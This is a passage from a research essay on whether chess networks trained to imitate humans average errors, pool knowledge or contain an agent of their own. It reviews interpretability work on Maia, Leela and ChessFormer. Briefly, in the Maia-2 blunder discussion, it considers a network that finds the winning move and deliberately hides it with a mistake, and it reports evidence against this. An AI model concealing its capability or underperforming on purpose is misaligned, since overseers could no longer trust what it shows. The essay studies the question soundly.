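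Individual heads account for part of the shift. One head in layer 2 had about the same effect on forks at every rating. For knight forks, a head in layer 5 and another in layer 7 had four to eight times as much effect at 2500 as at 700, and at 2500 they made up 30% of the total effect. The layer 5 head links valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could attack them. At higher ratings, the network thus seems to add specialized calculations to a simpler one it uses at every level.

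Greater depth in a network does not necessarily mean looking further ahead, because later layers don't correspond to later moves in a game. Litman points out that human players plan more moves ahead as they improve, but the results on chess puzzles don't support the comparison. Litman measured how much further the calculation for a puzzle's solution shifted than that for the best other move. The difference was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping margins of error, and close to zero for sacrifices. If the deeper layers were mainly calculating longer sequences, checkmates in three should have shown a larger shift than checkmates in one.

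Switching off a head also reveals little about what it calculates. In Litman's earlier post *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), a Maia-3 head that had seemed to detect knight forks turned out to work mainly by lowering the scores of pointless knight moves. The new study's descriptions of individual heads could need similar correction, though this wouldn't affect the measurements of depth.

### Learned look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

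The best evidence that a chess network can look ahead to future moves without a search program comes from Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only its policy network, which chooses a move in a single pass and is rated above 2600 on Lichess. The network has 15 layers and separate activations for each square, so researchers can look for information about a future move in the activations for the squares involved.

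The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. To focus on positions that need calculation, they removed the puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve and those that the main network got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook move to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

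The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board, ran the network on the altered position, and copied the activations for one square in one layer into a run on the original position. They chose changes that altered the main network's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network, so that simple patterns would be less likely to explain the result.

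In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's destination square (h4 in the example, counting Black's reply as the second move) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88. A reduction of that size in the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), lowers a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the change to the board, even the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

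Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. In more than 10% of the puzzles, removing this one connection reduced the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. The network has about 1.5 million such connections. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

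A probe given the destination of the first move identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The probe shows that the network contains information about the third move, and the interventions show that this information affects the first move.

The evidence comes from puzzles chosen because they were difficult and the network solved them. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as when a pawn captures a sacrificed knight. The results were weaker in the rest. The experiments also followed only one sequence of moves, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives.

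Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests and found that the network's activations contained information about the fifth move and, much more weakly, the seventh. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two continuations that were about equally good. Disturbing the activations on the square of one continuation's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other continuation. The network seemed to be comparing two plans, but Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

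The boundary between pattern recognition and lookahead may not be sharp. In the forum thread *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a commenter, evidently one of Jenner's team, describes a range of possibilities. A network could learn that a pawn on h7 can't safely capture on g6 in one kind of position, then apply the same idea to other pieces and positions. With enough such extensions, a pattern becomes more like a general method for examining future moves. The commenter guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle. Cruz's results fit this, because the same attention head responded to similar patterns of destination squares whether they came early or late in a sequence.

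Look-ahead doesn't always determine Leela's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Jenner and colleagues' tests still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, but the final layers increasingly favoured safe moves over attacking ones.

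Sandmann and colleagues then changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network then failed some puzzles it had previously solved. As with Maia-2, the network's activations contained a better answer than the move it played. But Sandmann and colleagues made the same change in every puzzle, whereas Jiao and colleagues had to select the relevant concept for each position.

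*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position where a newer Leela network undervalued an immediate checkmate. The network gave the checkmating queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. A program that checked the result of every legal move would have found the checkmate. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to the network giving too much importance to a defensive role of one pawn. They also found that the calculations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel.

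### Whether human games produce look-ahead

Leela's training favored look-ahead much more strongly than training on human games would. According to Jenner and colleagues, the network they studied learned from the results of an earlier Leela network's search. The search explored many possible continuations from each position, and the training target was the share of the search that each move received. This is a form of imitation, but of a program that calculated future moves. A network that could do some of that calculation internally would predict the program's choices better.

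To check which moves this training would favor, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the puzzles where the network lost the right answer. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the correct move. By contrast, if most weak players miss a checkmate in two, a network trained on their games has to give that checkmate a low probability, and it can predict well by learning which tempting moves those players choose instead. Strong human players do calculate, so training on their games should reward look-ahead more.

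None of the studies described here has found look-ahead in a network trained only on human games, and they hardly tested for it. Karvonen looked for the board and the players' skill in Chess-GPT's activations. Jiao and colleagues limited their study of Maia-2 to facts about the current board. Litman's results for checkmates of different lengths show no sign of look-ahead in Maia-3, but the study measured the average depth of calculation and didn't look for information about future moves. Monroe and colleagues found internal features in Maia-3 for tactics such as forks and pins, but say that explaining how the network supports planning will require deeper analysis.

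Earlier results suggest that any such look-ahead is limited. Adding a small amount of external search improved the original Maia networks' predictions most at the highest ratings, and Maia-3 predicted elite players' moves substantially better when Carlson added Stockfish's evaluations. These additions should have helped less if the networks already calculated as well as strong players. The networks could still look two or three moves ahead in some positions, as Leela does.

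Maia-3 would be a good network for a direct test. Like Leela, it has separate activations for each square and scores a move from its starting and destination squares, so Jenner and colleagues' methods should work with few changes. Researchers could run it on the same puzzles with the rating set to 700 and then to 2500. If information about the third move affected the choice of the first only at 2500, the high rating would be causing the network to look ahead. If the activations also contained that information at 700 but the network didn't use it, Jiao and colleagues' conclusion would apply to short plans as well as facts about the board.

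### Shared knowledge or separate players

The results for Maia-2 and Maia-3 fit better with one body of chess knowledge that the network uses differently at each rating than with a set of separate imitated players, each with its own knowledge. In Maia-2, probes and retrained output layers from the highest rating setting still work at the lowest. In Maia-3, the simple calculation in layer 2 contributes to forks at every rating, while more specialized heads gain influence as the rating rises. Chess-GPT has no rating input, but one vector can make it play better or worse, which also suggests that its weak and strong play are closely related.

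The network doesn't need any aim of its own to share knowledge across skill levels. A knight fork is the same whether a beginner or a master is playing, so a network with limited parameters can predict both players better by calculating it once. The shared knowledge also includes what the network learned from the strongest players in its training data, so some of its strength at a setting of 1000 may come from their games.

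Shared knowledge also affects the averaging account, because in a new position the network predicts the moves of 1000-rated players from general features of the position and what it has learned about how such players respond to them. Even if the most probable move is only an estimate of those players' most common choice, the same features may support a better move.

ChessFormer 1000 would provide a clearer test than Maia-2, because it learned only from players rated below 1000. Researchers could retrain its output layer to choose Stockfish's best moves, using ordinary positions without sorting them by concept. A linear output layer can only recombine information already in the activations. If the retrained network played well above a 1500 rating, that information would be enough for stronger play, and the original network would be limited largely by its training to predict weak players' choices.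 If it stayed near 1500, it would be more likely that a network of this size, trained on these games, had not learned enough chess to play better.

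## Averaged errors or an agent of the network's own

The studies of Maia-2 and Maia-3 add a third explanation for an imitation model's top move, between averaging and an agent of the network's own.

On the averaging account, the top move is an estimate of what most of the demonstrators, or most of those at the requested rating, would play. On the shared-competence account, the network pools what it learned from all its demonstrators, and the rating input determines how much of that knowledge affects the move. ChessFormer has no rating input, so clues in the earlier moves would have to determine this instead. On the agent account, a process inside the network selects moves because they lead to a win, and the network adds human mistakes to those choices in order to predict what people would play.

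Averaging and shared competence can both be true of the same network, because it could use knowledge pooled from many players to estimate which move would win a vote among them. The agent account also requires the network to choose moves based on their consequences.

On every account, training pushes the network towards the demonstrators' move frequencies where data are plentiful. The accounts differ on rare positions, on settings for which the data provide little information, and on what happens inside the network.

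### What the accounts predict

All three accounts predict that lowering the temperature helps, but they differ on what remains once the scattered mistakes are gone. If averaging explains the improvement, the majority's choice remains, and it should get better as the network imitates better players. If the network draws on a shared competence, the rating setting limits how much of it is used, so a higher setting should change the top move as well. If an agent within the network chooses its own moves and mistakes are then added, greedy play should depend much less on whose moves the network was predicting.

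Averaging depends on players making different mistakes. Shared competence depends on the range of skill in the data, because a network set to play like a weak player can use features it learned from strong ones. An agent would need varied positions to learn from, but it would matter little whether its demonstrators made varied mistakes.

If the network averages out players' errors, it should still make the blunders that players share, even when it always plays its most probable move. A network with shared competence should make those blunders at low settings and avoid them at high ones. An agent should avoid them in rare positions if it can find the refutation, however tempting the move is to people.

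Weak results against strong players are little evidence for any one account, because all three can explain them. If the network acts as a vote among its demonstrators, it fails where most of them can't calculate the answer. If it learned a shared competence, it fails in positions that require more than it learned, and if it is an agent, it fails in those that require more than it can calculate.

The three explanations differ most clearly in how often the model should play moves that no demonstrator would find. A vote can't produce such moves in familiar positions. Pooled knowledge might produce some by combining what different players know, and a capable agent should produce them regularly.

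| | Averaging | Shared competence | Agent | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Greedy play gives the majority's choice | The rating setting also changes the top move | Greedy strength depends little on whom the network imitates | ChessFormer 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500 near temperature zero; KataGo's greedy strength rose with its rank setting |
| Diversity | More varied mistakes, larger gain | A wider range of skill helps weak settings | Varied mistakes matter little | GPT-2 passed 80% accuracy with 100 demonstrators who each knew 20%, and could not pass 20% with one; the chess evidence rests on three rating caps |
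| Shared blunders | Greedy play repeats them | Low settings repeat them, high settings don't | Avoids those it can refute, in rare positions | Maia predicts over a quarter of the worst blunders exactly; retraining Maia-2's output layer raised best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% at the lowest settings |
| Strong opponents | Falls short where few demonstrators find the answer | Falls short at the limit of its knowledge | Falls short at the limit of its calculation | maia9 plays about 300 points below its demonstrators; Allie without search performed at 2136 against 2500-rated players |
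| Moves nobody would find | None in familiar positions | Some | Regular | Not counted in chess; outside it, a model answered 34% of questions that no demonstrator could, against 20% for a shortcut |

The temperature row contains the best evidence against the simplest form of the agent account. When KataGo's human-imitating network played greedily, it beat a program of its nominal rank even more often at 2 dan than at 8 kyu, so its greedy strength rose by more than the difference between the two programs. The strength of a single process that always played to win beneath a layer of human mistakes should have varied less. The ChessFormers' common ceiling could reflect either an agent of fixed strength or the limits of a small, briefly trained network.

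Maia-2's shared blunders are harder to interpret. At settings below the one where it first finds the best move, the original network failed to deal with the relevant threat or tactic in 93.7% of cases. After Jiao and colleagues retrained the output layer, the figure was 4.1%. This result would fit a network that had the knowledge but made little use of it, or one that worked out the winning move and then hid it by making a mistake. Litman's measurements of Maia-3 count against a simple version of the second explanation, and Jiao and colleagues say their results don't show deliberate concealment.

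Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to averaging. They expected people worried about superintelligent AI to cite the paper as evidence of a threat, and replied that it contains no evidence that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning. They also note that their theory assumes the same conditions in testing as in training. That assumption would have to be dropped before the theory could cover reasoning.

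The disclaimer is right about what the experiment established. The experiment doesn't exclude the other accounts, because its main findings fit them too. For example, low temperature greatly improved ChessFormer's play in a few positions. A vote would produce that pattern by outnumbering occasional blunders, but so would removing blunders that an agent had added to its own moves.

### The simulator view

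Another argument against the network having an agent of its own starts from what the network is trained to do. The essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus, is about models trained to predict any kind of data, including game states. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network, from simulacra, the characters and processes that appear when the network runs. The laws of physics govern the movements of both a person with plans and a falling rock, but the laws don't have the person's plans. Janus argues that a language model can likewise continue a story about a villain without sharing the villain's goals, and would continue one about the villain's enemy just as readily.

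Janus derives from this the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of competence, up to the limit of the model's own power. ChessFormer, for example, predicts White's move and then Black's, so within one game it continues two players with opposite aims. This switching of sides doesn't settle whether the network is an agent with a goal of its own. An agent that wanted White to win would not supply Black's best replies, but one that wanted whichever side is to move to win would, as engines do when they train against themselves.

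The thesis also explains how one network can play at both 1100 and 2000. It leaves open the possibility that matters most here, that the network has an agent of its own. The essay applies the simulator description only to the extent that training has produced a pure predictor, which depends on the particular network.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested a similar idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where they conflicted. Each author wrote whole articles, and a small network learned to continue them from 10,000 examples that didn't name the author. A probe identified the type of author 98% of the time from the network's activations halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for one type of author, 89% of the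 articles it wrote contained only that type's beliefs.

Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent, since its articles contradict one another, but that it can be made to act like one of the encyclopedia's authors. Chess-GPT is closely similar, because Karvonen found an estimate of the players' skill in its activations and used that estimate to make the network play better or worse. The argument from contradiction is weaker in chess, because nearly all chess players want to win, whereas the encyclopedia's authors disagreed about the world. A network that imitates chess players will try to win in every game, or appear to.

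Shanahan and colleagues argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", but that once the role-play can affect the world, for instance by sending email, the difference between acting as an agent and being one starts to look moot. Likewise, the distinction makes no practical difference to someone who loses to ChessFormer. It still matters for predicting what the network would do if the game changed, because a character drawn from the demonstrators should share their limits.

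### When predicting people takes more than they know

In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI trained to predict humans can surpass them. They imagine an AI trained on texts up to 1601 that has to predict the astronomer Tycho Brahe's notes. Brahe recorded where Mars stood each night without knowing the laws of its motion. An AI that worked out those laws would predict the next entry better, so training would favour discovering them.

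The argument is valid in principle, but it depends on Brahe's notes containing information about Mars that came from outside his mind, whereas a chess move comes from the player's own judgement. The closest equivalent to Mars in a chess game is the opponent. When a player leaves a bishop undefended without foreseeing its capture, the capture still appears in the record, and predicting it requires seeing what the player missed. But the opponent saw it, and the network is trained to imitate the opponent too. Training therefore rewards learning more than any one player noticed, but not more than all the players noticed together.

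The training loss makes the incentive measurable. Suppose 10% of weak players find a difficult winning move. A network that recognizes it and predicts all the moves correctly has a lower loss than one that gives it only 1% and spreads the rest among the other moves in the right proportions. The difference is

0.1 log(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.14

or about a tenth of Maia-2's average loss per move. If only one player in a thousand finds the move, and the second network again gives it a tenth of its true probability, the difference is 0.0014. If nobody finds it, giving it any probability at all increases the loss. Imitation therefore rewards a network for finding moves roughly in proportion to how many demonstrators find them.

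A general method for finding the moves that 10% of players see could also find moves that none of them see. The network would still have to rate those moves as unlikely, because its demonstrators don't play them. Greedy play would therefore not select them unless someone retrained the output layer or otherwise changed how the network used what it had learned. So the averaging account could be right about how a network plays even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what it has learned.

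Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might also make fewer mistakes because the part of it that predicts human mistakes isn't prone to them, which is close to the agent account. Their example of a system that learned from people and beat them is the Go program AlphaGo. But AlphaGo also practised against itself and searched ahead, and earlier Go networks that only imitated strong players reached a middling expert level without search. They also mention a result that points the other way, in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics, so a network can predict a record well without finding the law behind it.

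### Committees as agents

The contrast between a vote and an agent holds only if a committee isn't an agent, which some philosophers would dispute. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* treats companies and AI systems as parallel cases of non-human agents that pursue goals. If companies can be agents, an averaged crowd of chess players may also be one, with winning as its goal.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group must do more than take votes to count as an agent. A group whose members are each consistent can still contradict itself if it decides connected questions by separate majority votes. Suppose 100 players vote on a move, and 40 want to sacrifice a knight and follow with the queen, 35 want to castle and 25 want to retreat. The sacrifice wins. On the next turn, the 60 who voted for other moves may all prefer to win back a pawn, in which case the group will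 have given up the knight without playing the attack that would have justified it.

An imitation model has some protection against this that Ben lacks. In the training data, only the 40 players who chose the sacrifice reach the next position, so most of the moves recorded there are the queen move. Because the network learns from players who had a reason to be in that position, its successive moves may be more consistent with each other than a live audience's.

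One could therefore call a well-trained imitator a group agent without abandoning the averaging account, because its aim and moves would still come from the players it imitates. The agent account makes a different claim, that the network's strength comes from a process of its own that isn't a blend of the players' processes.

### A measure of goal-directedness

A copy of someone who is trying to win will look as though it is trying to win, so goal-directed behaviour alone can't decide between the accounts. A formal measure makes the difficulty precise. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. They compare the system with imaginary agents that pursue a goal more or less competently. For a single decision, such an agent takes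 action d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s))

U(d, s) is how much the action is expected to achieve. The number β stands for competence: at zero the agent acts at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better the best-fitting agent of this kind predicts the behaviour than a random choice among n actions does:

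MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/n)

Their main example is a mouse that can smell whether cheese is on its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random choice gives log 0.5, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walked to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

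Lowering the temperature raises this score without changing the mouse. At τ = 0.5 the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06, and the score rises from 0.19 to 0.47. The reason is general. If a policy already has the form exp(βU), raising it to the power 1/τ gives exp(βU/τ), so halving the temperature is the same as doubling β. (In a long game the match isn't exact, because the imaginary agent also allows for its own later mistakes.)

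People's moves don't follow that formula exactly, but the trap example from the proofs gives a similar answer when the same shares of players choose each move. If every position has 13 legal moves, with a value of 1 for the best and 0 for the rest, the maximum score is log 13, or 2.56.

| Way of choosing the move | MEG, 10% traps | MEG, 50% traps |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (τ = 1) | 0.41 | 0.45 |
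| τ = 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.96 |
| Greedy play | 1.99 | 0.63 |

In this example the score rises when sharpening makes the best moves more common and falls when it makes shared blunders more common. A program that looked up recorded votes in a table would gain exactly as much from sharpening as a network with an aim of its own, so comparing scores at different temperatures can't show which account is right. MacDermott and colleagues saw the same dependence on noise in a small simulated world with a cliff, where the score fell towards zero as they replaced more of an agent's moves with random ones.

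They acknowledge the measure's limits. It describes behaviour only under the conditions tested, so a goal that happens to accompany the true one can score just as well. A policy that always does the worst thing scores as high as one that always does the best. They suggest observing how behaviour changes under interventions and hope to apply the measure to a network's internal activity.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. One of their objections is that the measure treats everything around the system as chance, whereas a mouse competing with another mouse has to reason about what its rival will do. Chess has the same problem, though researchers could reduce it by testing against a fixed opponent, such as one level of Stockfish. Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer.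 They ask how one would tell whether a tennis player wants to win or wants to win by a certain margin. With Maia-2 set to 1100, one would have to distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of playing like an 1100-rated player who is trying to win.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. They object equally to probing a network's activations for goals, because the researcher must first decide what counts as a goal. Even if they are right, the three accounts predict different moves in some situations, and researchers can test those predictions without settling what a goal is.

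### Experiments that could separate the accounts

An obvious test is to change what counts as a win, and one experiment has come close to doing so. Mészáros and colleagues trained a network on standard chess and had it play Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every pawn. The network finished last of six in a tournament against levels 0 to 4 of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that knows Horde's rules. Its Lichess rating was 1550 in standard bullet chess but 1178 in Horde, better than only 8.4% of players.

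The network did better as Black, whose goal had changed, than as White. Mészáros and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned that capturing pieces is good. Their table implies that it won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. They write that it won 76 games as Black, but that appears to be the total for both colours. Black also won about 61% of the games between the engines, so the advantage of playing Black could explain the difference.

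There are other reasons why Horde can't separate the two accounts. Capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess, so a player unaware of the new goal would often play suitable moves. The network had also learned from Stockfish's choices rather than people's, so there was no varied crowd to average. And because nobody told the network about the new goal, it would keep favouring moves that lead to checkmate under either account.

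A better version would briefly train an imitation model on a small number of human games in a variant where normally good moves are bad, such as one where players try to lose all their pieces. If the network chose moves by their consequences, a small change in its goal should redirect much of its knowledge. If it had mainly learned which moves people favour, it should need many more examples. None of the studies described here has tried this.

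Unfamiliar positions under the usual rules are a narrower test of whether the network's knowledge extends beyond positions like those in its data. Mészáros and colleagues also ran a tournament in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows. The network was about 210 rating points above level 1 of ordinary Stockfish in standard chess but about 25 points below it in Chess960. On Lichess, however, its Chess960 rating of 1571 was close to its standard rating. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose strength in Chess960 because they too rely on familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches as usual. That would fit the large drop Ruoss and colleagues measured, since their network played bots.

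The limits were clearer when Mészáros and colleagues filled boards with up to 15 white knights. The network still chose a legal move 90% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2% of positions. These tests show how far learned chess knowledge generalizes, but none used a model of human players or compared temperatures.

A more direct test of ChessFormer would use positions where nearly all demonstrators err. Researchers could collect positions that aren't in its training data, show each to several hundred players rated below 1000, and keep those where fewer than one in ten finds the best move. If averaging explains ChessFormer 1000's strength, the model, playing greedily, should nearly always choose the crowd's most common mistake. If it often found the best move instead, averaging could not be the whole explanation. Jiao and colleagues have come closest to this test, but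 they defined blunders by the moves Maia-2 chose at its lowest setting rather than by a crowd's moves, and Maia-2's training data included strong players.

Researchers could sharpen the test by using pairs of almost identical positions. With small changes to the board, like those Jenner and colleagues used on Leela, they could look for pairs in which the best move differs but most weak players play the same move. A network that predicts the players' habits should also play that move in both positions, while one that selects moves by their consequences should change its move.

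The role of diversity also needs a direct test, because ChessFormer's three rating caps changed both the players' skill and the variety of their moves. Researchers could train one network on games by ten players and another on the same number of games by ten thousand players of the same rating. If averaging explains the gain from low temperature, the gain should be larger for the second network, because ten people's habits leave more errors that a vote can't remove. The comparison would have to account for differences in the openings the two groups play.

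The last test would involve looking inside the network. Zhang and colleagues plotted ChessFormer's final-layer activations and found that positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together, so the network seems to represent who is ahead. Nobody has shown that it uses this information to choose moves. Researchers could alter its estimate for one possible continuation and leave the rest of the board representation unchanged. If ChessFormer then preferred moves leading to whichever outcome now looked better, even where the players it learned from would not, that would be evidence for a process that pursues winning.
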